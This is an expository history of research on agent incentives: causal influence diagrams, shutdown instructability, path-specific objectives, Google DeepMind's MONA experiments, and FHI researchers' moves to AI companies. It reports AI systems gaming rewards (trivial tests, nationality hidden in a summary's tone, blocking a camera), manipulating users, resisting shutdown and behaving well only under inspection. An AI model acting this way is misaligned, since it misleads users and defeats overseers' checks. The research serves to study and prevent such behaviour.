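The 2020 theory describes an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, over one continuous life. Developers often train language models differently. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the reward model first learns from judgements of answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. Reinforcement learning follows, and each episode consists of one prompt and one answer.

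If the reward model stays fixed during reinforcement learning, the language model cannot rig the reward model's learning, because nothing it writes can change the reward model. The language model can still find answers that the reward model scores too highly, much as DeepMind's Atari agent exploited its reward model by pretending to shoot the spider. A developer needs different remedies for an agent that exploits a mistake in a fixed reward model and one that changes what the reward model will learn.

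Some developers also collect new judgements during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this "online" form from the "offline" form, in which all the comparisons exist beforehand. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also describes repeatedly refining the reward model with the updated language model and more human feedback. What the language model writes in one round affects what people judge, and so what the reward model rewards in the next, which probably makes the process riggable in Armstrong's terms.

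Training does not necessarily encourage a model to rig its reward model. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) explains why, using the example of an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If training rewards the assistant for users' total satisfaction, it may learn to push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, an action might still change what they want later, but that change would not raise the action's own rating, so training would not favour the action for causing it. The same applies to single answers to single prompts, because an answer that shifts the next version of the reward model gets no extra credit for doing so.

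So the theory is mainly relevant to training methods that give the model time to influence whoever provides the reward before they provide it. Language models that work as agents can have this opportunity. Suppose a programming agent can discuss with its user what to build, and gets a single rating when it has finished. It could talk the user into an easier feature, build that well, and earn a higher rating than it would have for a fair attempt at the original request. The user is in the same position as the parents, and the agent has chosen what question to ask. A developer can't use the theorems to work out how often training would produce such an agent, because that depends on how often the model happens to try the trick and how much the trick raises its rating.

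The counterfactual construction suggests one safeguard: have someone other than the user grade the result against what the user wanted before the conversation began. But users also change their minds for good reasons. If the agent points out that the original plan would not have worked and the user changes it, this grader would mark the agent down for good advice.

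## Causal diagrams of agents' incentives, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, Ryan Carey of FHI and Tom Everitt of DeepMind developed a way to use diagrams of the causes and effects around an agent to find, before anyone has trained it, what it could influence to increase its reward. For example, a programming agent could gain by persuading its user to accept an easier feature.

### From conversations at FHI to a working group

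Carey took a medical degree in Australia and a master's in bioinformatics in London before turning to AI safety. His CV lists junior posts at FHI and MIRI in 2016 and 2017, an internship at OpenAI in 2018, and a research fellowship at FHI from that November. He led FHI's AI safety team from 2019. Everitt, Hutter's former student, was at DeepMind. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey recalls discussing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models with Everitt at FHI in 2019, and how they might apply to problems in AI safety.

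DeepMind published first, with *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, preprint, September 2019), which had no author from FHI. Its long list of people thanked begins with Carey and includes Armstrong, but does not separate their contributions. The preprint defined an agent as having an observation incentive for a variable if knowing it would help the agent, and an intervention incentive if setting it would help.

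That same year, Carey gave a talk at DeepMind's safety seminar titled "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour", and the first joint preprint used the same title. In the preprint, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argued that the 2019 definitions were too broad because they counted things the agent had no way to achieve. Under those definitions, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive for its opponent to resign at once, and a pilot would have an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. The preprint therefore added two narrower concepts, one for what an agent can influence and one for what it can respond to.

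*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) merged the two preprints and kept all four concepts, two from DeepMind's preprint and two from the collaboration's. Legg co-wrote all three papers.

Carey and Everitt made their collaboration a formal working group on causal models of incentives, probably in late 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute gave that date in a 2021 announcement. Carey's CV gives 2021, but the announcement is closer to the event. The group's other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Everitt was an author of all four papers in the announcement, including a study with Langlois of agents whose actions are modified, and Carey was an author of one. Carey began his doctorate in statistics in 2020, stayed on the institute's staff until July 2022, and then spent about three months as an intern at DeepMind.

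### How to read a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and utility nodes stand for what the agent tries to maximize, such as its reward. The other nodes, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes, stand for facts about the world.

An arrow normally means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. The modeller does not specify how the decision depends on this information, because the agent chooses that rule, called the policy.

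Some of the tests use d-separation, a standard idea from Pearl's work. Two nodes are d-separated if learning about one cannot provide information about the other, given what the agent already knows. To test this, a modeller checks whether every path between them is blocked, including paths that run against the arrows.

In an example from the 2019 preprint, a program recommends how many calories a user should eat to get fit. The program has the user's step count, which reflects physical activity, and activity affects which diet works best. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count would add nothing, because the only path from the estimate to the user's activity goes through the step count, which the program already has. In general, knowing a variable in the middle of a chain of causes blocks the path through it. Knowing a common cause also blocks the path between its effects,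 so one effect provides no further information about the other.

Common effects work the opposite way. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Hearing about an earthquake normally provides no information about burglars, but if the alarm is ringing, that news makes a burglary less likely. The path between two causes is therefore closed until the agent learns about their common effect or something it causes.

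### The four incentive concepts

| Concept | What it means for a variable X | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better if it knew X before deciding | Draw an arrow from X into the decision. X must not be d-separated from every utility node the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in X | Delete the arrows into the decision from observations that fail the test above. A path along the remaining arrows must lead from X to the decision |
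| Value of control | The agent could do better if it could set X as well | After the same deletion, a path along the arrows must lead from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's decision can change its utility by changing X | A path along the arrows must lead from the decision through X to a utility node |

The value-of-information test applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because an agent cannot know the results of a decision before making it.

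Everitt and colleagues proved that if a diagram fails one of these tests, the corresponding incentive is absent whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If the diagram passes, some choice of probabilities and rewards produces the incentive, but the actual ones may not. A designer can therefore use the tests to rule out an incentive, but not to confirm that one is present.

### The grade predictor and race

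In the first example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model receives each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. By assumption, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these.

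The high school has value of information because it is connected to the grade through education. Gender has none because it is connected only to the prediction. An optimal model can therefore ignore gender, and the test for a response incentive deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. A path remains from race through high school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race.

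Race has no value of information here, since the model already knows the school and race would add nothing about the grade. A designer who checked only for value of information would miss a fairness problem. If a student's race had been different, the student might have attended a different school, and an optimal model would then make a different prediction if students at the two schools tend to get different grades. This violates counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's race had been different. Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal policy violates this standard.

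The university can remove the incentive by withholding the applicant's school from the model. This deletes the arrow from school to prediction, so no path leads from race to the prediction. But the model's only remaining input is gender, which doesn't help predict grades, so it can do no better than predict the same grade for everybody. A practical redesign would need another input that helps predict grades and that race does not affect.

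Deleting the arrow also gives race value of information, because the school no longer supplies the information that race would. If somebody later adds an input that correlates with race, such as a postcode, the model has an incentive to use it.

### The recommender that changes its users

The second example is a program that chooses a series of posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The program has a model of the user's original opinions.

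Every variable in this diagram has value of control, including the user's original opinions, since the program would do better with a user who had always been easy to please. But the program cannot change those original opinions. Only the clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on a path from the decision to the clicks, so only they can have an instrumental control incentive.

Suppose the user would click on five out of ten gardening posts, which would leave their opinions unchanged. A series of angry political posts would get few clicks at first, but the user would become angrier and click on seven in all, so the program chooses the political posts. Now suppose the user saw those same political posts but still had the opinions they would have had after the gardening posts. If they would click on only two, the change of opinion accounts for five of the seven clicks, and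 the program has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The formal definition makes this comparison and requires a difference under every optimal policy. It excludes side effects, so there would be no incentive if the posts changed the user's opinions but those opinions made no difference to clicks.

To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues change the utility from actual clicks to the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, which removes the arrow from the changed opinions to the utility. The political posts now score two and the gardening posts five, so the program shows gardening. It still has an incentive to get predicted clicks, which makes it useful. But the prediction has to be about the original user. If the designers train the click model on what people click after a long session of political posts, changed opinions affect the utility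 again through the model. One way to avoid this is to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered alone.

The envelope remedy from the reward-learning work has the same structure.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of repair into a general training method. Sebastian Farquhar was then at both Oxford and DeepMind. The method is meant for what they call delicate parts of the environment, where the right aim is hard to specify and pursuing any aim could easily do harm. For example, designers would not want to write a reward function for the right political beliefs, so it is better if the agent has no reason to influence a person's political beliefs.

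The designer picks a default action or policy and estimates how the delicate variable would develop under it. Training then scores each action as if the delicate variable had developed that way, regardless of the action's actual effect on it.

In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, which makes that path worth nothing, so it takes the long one. It has no incentive to move the person, but it still takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason.

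Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked in this example. Their method is for cases where nobody knows how to set the penalty.

They also tested it on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and it added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics.

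The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability, and they point out that earlier proposals, including the counterfactual remedy of Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, rely on the same assumption without stating it. The scores are also hard to calculate because, beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure an action's effect along one path alone. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions.

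### Human control of shutdown

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt then applied the diagrams to the shutdown problem that Soares, Armstrong and their co-authors had left open in 2015. They use the example of a chatbot rewarded in training for keeping a user talking. It could manipulate the user into not ending the conversation, or open a new window after the user has ended it.

They call a system shutdown instructable if it satisfies three conditions:

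- Obedience: it shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
- Vigilance: it ensures that the person asks whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better for them than letting it continue.
- Caution: shutting it down would not leave the person worse off than some neutral level, which they set at zero.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the system does not harm the person on average. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down is no worse than zero. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

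An alternative is a system that works out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user's instruction and then does the opposite. It may know the user's values well enough to shut down at the right times. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down. Carey and Everitt proved that a system remains better than shutdown under such changes of mind exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, provided the changes do not make the user less vigilant.

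They compared four algorithms against their definition. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to prepare for shutdown, a flaw that Soares and colleagues had found. Causal indifference trains the agent to do well both with and without a shutdown request, while ignoring its own influence on whether the request comes. This agent does prepare for shutdown, but it has no incentive to keep the person properly informed. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works if the agent can learn exactly what the person wants, but it can fail if the agent starts with the wrong assumptions or the person gives poor instructions.

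The fourth algorithm, their own, maximises the agent's objective subject to the three conditions. It is guaranteed to work whenever the conditions can be met, but two of them, vigilance and caution, are defined by what is good for the person. A designer who could calculate that precisely could train the agent to pursue it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and treat the conditions as a target for approximate methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires the person to be vigilant with certainty.

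The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while talking its overseer into giving it more computing power might still satisfy all three conditions, because its overall effect would be good.

### Short-sighted training at Google DeepMind

The clearest use of the diagrams in training came in January 2025, from a Google DeepMind team that included Farquhar and Rohin Shah. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", dealt with multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent's early action sets up an undeserved reward later.

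MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. An agent trained only this way would never prepare for anything, so an overseer adds a second reward for actions that look useful for the future. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In a diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from each action through later states to later rewards, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on all those states and rewards. MONA leaves later rewards out of the utility for the current action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent then has incentives to control the immediate state, reward and approval, but nothing after that. It may still try to fool the overseer about the current action, but it gains nothing by setting up a later deception.

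They tested this in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes all with the same answer, so bad code could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

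In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an English applicant with identical figures had "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

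The third environment adapts a toy problem that Armstrong published in 2015. An agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera then detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from DeepMind's released results for neural-network agents. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

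In those results the overseer's approval came from a perfect calculation. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence against learned approval, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps and DeepMind had used about a million. It does show that a lack of cheating can mean the agent hasn't learned to do much.

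The overseer must also base approval on predicted results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the model learned to pass the nationality to the copy and the cheating returned. MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests.

Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future AI systems whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because it prevents an agent from finding good strategies that people don't understand, along with bad ones. For example, a program trained this way would probably not have found AlphaGo's 37th move. The diagrams helped them state and prove what the method does, but the idea of rewarding an agent for actions an overseer approves of goes back at least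 to a 2014 proposal by Christiano.

### Who is the agent?

All these results depend on drawing the right diagram, including correctly identifying which parts of the system are agents. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed that a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently and it could learn about the difference.

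In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right to look for cheese. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it will not change its shape if the pipe gets wider.

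A thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would keep switching the heater in the same way if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently in that case. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. Modellers have to decide whether a diagram describes a finished system or its training, because the two may adapt to different things.

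*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses a case where an obvious choice of diagram gives the wrong answer about incentives. In actor-critic methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts the reward they will bring. If a modeller draws the two as separate agents and applies the usual test to each, neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the environment. But the combined system seems to have one, because it learns to choose actions that lead to rewarding states. The paper proves that a simpler diagram, with a single agent pursuing the reward, is a valid summary of the detailed one, and that agent has the incentive.

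Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that a modeller needs to know the causal relationships, but said these often follow from design choices, such as what the agent can observe and what it is rewarded for. This answer works well for a recommender's inputs and objective, but less well for how posts change a user's opinions, which no designer chooses.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), the language model agent itself draws a causal diagram of its situation, uses it to decide what to do, and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram, but if the agent leaves out a harmful effect, it will also reason as if that effect did not exist.

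### Carey's assessment and the replies

At the end of his thesis, Carey judges the approach a success as a way to organise the subject, citing the path-specific objectives paper, which brought several separate safety proposals into one framework. He calls it only a partial success as a source of specifications for real AI systems, since few researchers had tried to apply it in practice. Later researchers used the diagrams to define other concepts. The Causal Incentives Working Group's website lists papers on deception and intention, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

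One reason is that the tests show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. A recommender that gains one click in a million by changing users' opinions gets the same result as one that gains half its clicks that way. To measure the strength, a researcher must compare what happened with a mixture of two situations, such as a user who saw political posts but has the opinions of one who saw gardening posts, and no such user exists to observe. Carey suggested adding assumptions that would make the strength measurable, or finding definitions that are easier to test.

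The theory also mostly concerns single decisions and optimal agents. A modeller can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or assume a policy for later decisions and study only the next one. Carey, Everitt and Chris van Merwijk found a complete test for value of information in one class of diagrams with several decisions. Carey's thesis extends part of this result to a wider class, but the problem of finding a complete test for all diagrams remains open.

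The assumption of optimality is harder to relax. Carey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that incentives imperfectly predict the behaviour of any agent "smart enough" to do what helps it. A trained model may miss an opportunity in its diagram. It may also have picked up habits or goals elsewhere, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA cannot stop a model from cheating for reasons its reinforcement learning did not create. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive, however people describe it, does not affect an agent's behaviour if it plays no part in the agent's decision problem.

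Removing an incentive may also require a causal model of the environment, and most leading AI systems don't contain one that designers can read. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Everitt argued that an agent must have learned a causal model if it does well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment. Carey replied that real systems are not that general, and that what they have learned may be spread over millions of numerical weights, where it is hard to find.

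Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, partly answered the second objection with a procedure that needs only the agent's behaviour. It applies to agents that can pursue any goal made up of a sequence of steps, and it offers the agent a choice of two mutually exclusive goals. For example, the agent might have to try a door 100 times and have it open either at most 60 times or more than 60. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and so which it treats as more likely to succeed. By varying the threshold of 60, an observer can work out the probability the agent assigns to the door opening.

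If the true probability of some result is P, their bound on the error of this estimate is:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goal the agent can handle. An agent with failure rate δ (delta) succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of 1,001 steps, the error is also at most 0.07.

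The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps could be wrong by 0.015, so its behaviour might not show whether an accident has a one-in-a-hundred chance or is impossible. The bound does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work.

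The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules do not change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state. The procedure still recovers what an agent expects to follow from its actions, but the strength of an instrumental control incentive also depends on situations nobody can observe. Carey had already made this objection to the 2024 result. He advised starting from a safety problem, such as keeping an AI system under control, and using the incentive concepts only where they help.

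## Researchers who left FHI for industry, and the institute's closure, 2017 to 2026

Ryan Carey interned at DeepMind for three months, but several of his FHI colleagues took longer-term jobs at AI companies. Some were technical researchers. Others had studied how governments and companies should deal with AI, and one of these now directs such work at Google DeepMind.

### Who moved, and where they went

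The seven people in the table below all held a post or internship at FHI before joining a leading AI developer. The table leaves out anyone whose move has no clear public record, so seven is a minimum.

| Name | Role at FHI | AI developer and year of joining | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Research fellow in 2016, then research associate | DeepMind, 2016; OpenAI, 2021; Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic |
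| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director of GovAI, from 2017 | DeepMind, 2021 | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance, Google DeepMind (2026) |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder and one of the leaders of GovAI | OpenAI, by 2023 | Chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the Prime Minister (2026) |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Project manager for external relations | DeepMind, 2022 | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind (2025) |
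| Zachary Kenton | Research assistant | DeepMind, about 2019 | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Toby Shevlane | Part-time researcher at GovAI during his doctorate | DeepMind, by 2023 | Chief executive of Mantic, an AI forecasting company (2026) |
| Neel Nanda | Intern, 2020 or 2021 | Anthropic, about 2021; DeepMind, 2023 | Head of a research team at Google DeepMind (2025) |

The 2026 posts come from GovAI's *Team*, a list of the centre's staff and affiliates.

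Leike and Dafoe went straight from FHI to DeepMind. Kenton and Farquhar first spent time at OATML, a machine learning group in Oxford's computer science department. Kenton writes in *About me* that he did a doctorate on string theory and cosmology and then worked as a research assistant under Owain Evans at FHI. He was at OATML in 2018 and 2019, according to OATML's *Zac Kenton*. While there, he, Evans and two colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds and then moved them to new ones. Even agents that behaved almost perfectly in 1,000 training worlds did not reliably avoid catastrophes in the new ones. Some simple changes to the method made catastrophes rarer but did not eliminate them. Evans had run into a similar problem in his 2017 Atari experiment. Kenton then joined DeepMind's safety team and led the work on how to tell which systems are agents.

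Farquhar, the lead author of the MONA paper, took a less direct route from FHI to DeepMind. *Seb Farquhar*, an undated profile on an effective altruism website, describes a former management consultant who was handling FHI's external relations. He then took a doctorate in machine learning at OATML and has worked on DeepMind's safety team since 2022, according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar*. A profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also titled *Sebastian Farquhar*, gives his later rank. FHI had therefore employed him as a manager, and he got his technical training elsewhere in Oxford.

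Nanda had the weakest connection to the institute. After a mathematics degree, he spent a year on internships at FHI, DeepMind and a research centre in Berkeley. 80,000 Hours, which helped him get the FHI internship, reports that the three convinced him he could make a career in AI safety. He learned his speciality, mechanistic interpretability, at Anthropic under Chris Olah. Researchers in this field try to work out what calculations a neural network performs. Introducing an interview in February, Filan (2023) said Nanda was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team for language models. By the end of 2025 he led the company's mechanistic interpretability team, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*.

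Many other FHI researchers stayed out of the large AI companies. Evans runs a non-profit in Berkeley called Truthful AI. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to develop safe AI, and Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford University to work on AI governance. Eric Drexler is at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. Cullen O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI. At FHI he led the proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to share any enormous profits. Leung worked at a company before moving into government.

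### From international relations to AI governance

Dafoe was a professor at Yale before he came to Oxford. He had studied peace between great powers and whether states go to war for reputation and honour, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*.

At FHI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled a race between AI developers who can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If the winner takes everything, each developer has a reason to cut back on safety, even though a disaster would harm them all. Solving the technical problem of safe AI would not by itself remove that reason, and in 2017 Dafoe set up a programme at FHI, GovAI, to study what would. He published his research agenda in 2018. Sandberg writes that the field of AI governance now had "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". GovAI grew into the institute's largest team.

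GovAI had some contact with DeepMind before Dafoe moved there. Ben Garfinkel, one of its early researchers, gave a talk at the company in 2020 on why technology might improve privacy. He and Dafoe were also working on a paper about "structured transparency", the use of cryptography and similar tools to let someone learn one fact from a dataset without seeing the rest. Its first author, Andrew Trask, is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and an affiliate of GovAI.

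### Open problems in cooperative AI

The largest joint work on governance, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, came out in December 2020. Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues wrote it while Dafoe was still at FHI and most of his co-authors were at DeepMind. They proposed a field of research on how AI could help people, machines and organisations improve their joint welfare.

Dafoe and his co-authors first distinguished situations by how much the agents' interests conflict. In a two-player game like Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Drivers choosing which side of the road to use have almost entirely common interests and only need to coordinate. Most situations in life fall between these extremes. AI researchers had achieved their greatest successes, including DeepMind's AlphaGo, in games of pure conflict, and Dafoe and his co-authors wanted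 more work on the other cases.

They also separated the perspective of an agent deciding how to act among others from that of a planner designing the rules for everybody. For example, a self-driving car has to coordinate with other cars at a junction, whereas a traffic authority can change the junction.

The paper then groups the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Agents have to predict what others will do and know what those others want, share information even when they have some reason to lie, and make promises others can rely on. In larger groups, they also need norms, reputations or authorities to support these abilities.

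Commitment is the easiest of these to show with numbers. Suppose two companies' software agents each decide whether to share traffic data.

| | Second agent shares | Second agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First agent shares | 3 for each | 0 for the first, 4 for the second |
| First agent withholds | 4 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 for each |

Each agent gets more by withholding, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore withhold and get 1, though they could each have had 3 by sharing. An unconditional promise by the first agent to share does not help, because the second would still withhold and get 4. But if the first agent can bind itself to share only if the second does, the second gets 3 by sharing and 1 by withholding, so it shares. Only one agent needs to be able to commit this way, as long as the other can verify the commitment. Software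 may be better at this than people, because one program can sometimes inspect another's code.

Each agent in this example does exactly what its owner wants, but without the commitment, both owners lose as a result. The earlier papers from FHI and DeepMind dealt with a single agent and the people who train or interrupt it. Even a complete solution to that single-agent problem would not prevent this loss.

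Dafoe and his co-authors also discussed how better cooperation could do harm. Pricing programs might cooperate to overcharge customers, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The paper offers no general way to get the benefits of cooperation without these dangers. It proposes a programme for research and contains no new theorems or experiments.

It led to a new organisation, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Dafoe is a founder and trustee, and the research director, Lewis Hammond, joined FHI in 2019.

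In 2021 Dafoe joined DeepMind. GovAI left Oxford the same year, and Garfinkel is now its executive director. In an interview with Wiblin, Dafoe divided his work at the company into safety, governance and planning for later developments. The safety work includes tests for dangerous abilities and produced the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The governance work covers advice on norms, policies and regulation.

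### Testing models for extreme risks

Toby Shevlane, a former GovAI researcher, made the argument for such tests. He had a law degree and had worked as a judicial assistant at the Court of Appeal in London. For his Oxford doctorate, he studied how AI researchers decide what to publish, with OpenAI's release of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as case studies. He worked part-time at GovAI during his doctorate and then joined Google DeepMind's strategy and governance team.

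Toby Shevlane led *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which came out in May 2023. Its abstract opens with the problem that the usual ways of building general-purpose AI tend to produce harmful abilities along with useful ones. For example, a developer who trains a model to write good software may also get one that can break into other people's software, and may not find out until afterwards.

Shevlane and his co-authors used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to run two kinds of evaluation on every powerful model. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether the model could cause such harm, for example by attacking computer networks, manipulating people or helping somebody obtain a weapon. Alignment evaluations test whether it would tend to use its abilities that way.

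The two kinds of test serve different purposes. A model's intentions matter much less if it is unable to do serious damage. But when a model is capable of serious damage, good behaviour in ordinary use is not enough to show that it is safe, because a criminal might misuse it or a spy might steal it. The paper therefore proposes a deliberately pessimistic rule, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Only strong evidence of alignment and of control over its use could then justify releasing it.

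Some dangerous plans require several abilities, but a model doesn't need to have all of them, because it could pay or persuade a person to do the part it can't. A test that gives the model a whole task and no outside help may therefore underestimate what the model could accomplish.

Shevlane and his co-authors wanted test results to affect decisions well before release. A company could test a small model first, and delay or change the training of a larger one if the small one showed worrying signs. It could also release a model in stages, protect it more carefully against theft, and report its findings to governments and other developers. They also asked for outside researchers and auditors to have access to models, since a company has an interest in passing its own tests.

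The tests are better at proving danger than safety. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, it might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. Alignment is even harder to establish. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, much as some of Langlois and Everitt's agents behaved well only under inspection. Shevlane and his co-authors acknowledged this problem and noted that some harms depend on how society uses a model, which nobody can observe in a laboratory.

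The people from FHI who worked on the paper had kept working together after moving to different organisations. Shevlane, Farquhar and Dafoe were then at Google DeepMind, Leung was at OpenAI, and Garfinkel was at GovAI. Paul Christiano, once an FHI research associate, was running a non-profit that tested models. Shevlane has since left Google DeepMind to run Mantic.

### Leike at OpenAI and Anthropic

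Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021 and became its head of alignment. In July 2023 the company put him and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

One of the team's first results was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors included Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former FHI intern. People may one day have to train systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. To study a similar situation with existing models, the researchers used a weak language model in place of the human teacher. A model at about the level of GPT-2 labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels.

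GPT-4 did better than its teacher on a range of language tasks, rather than simply copying its mistakes. When training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for training reward models, the task closest to how companies align their systems. The experiment was also an imperfect imitation of people supervising a superhuman system, because a weak model's mistakes may be easier to recognize than the ones people would make.

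Both heads of the team left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic that month to continue the same line of research, and Ough lists him as still there.

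### Contracts, pay and access to models

Money was probably part of the reason for these moves. FHI had to pay its staff on Oxford's salary scales, however generous its donors were. Ough writes that some of the institute's administrators could have earned vast salaries in business.

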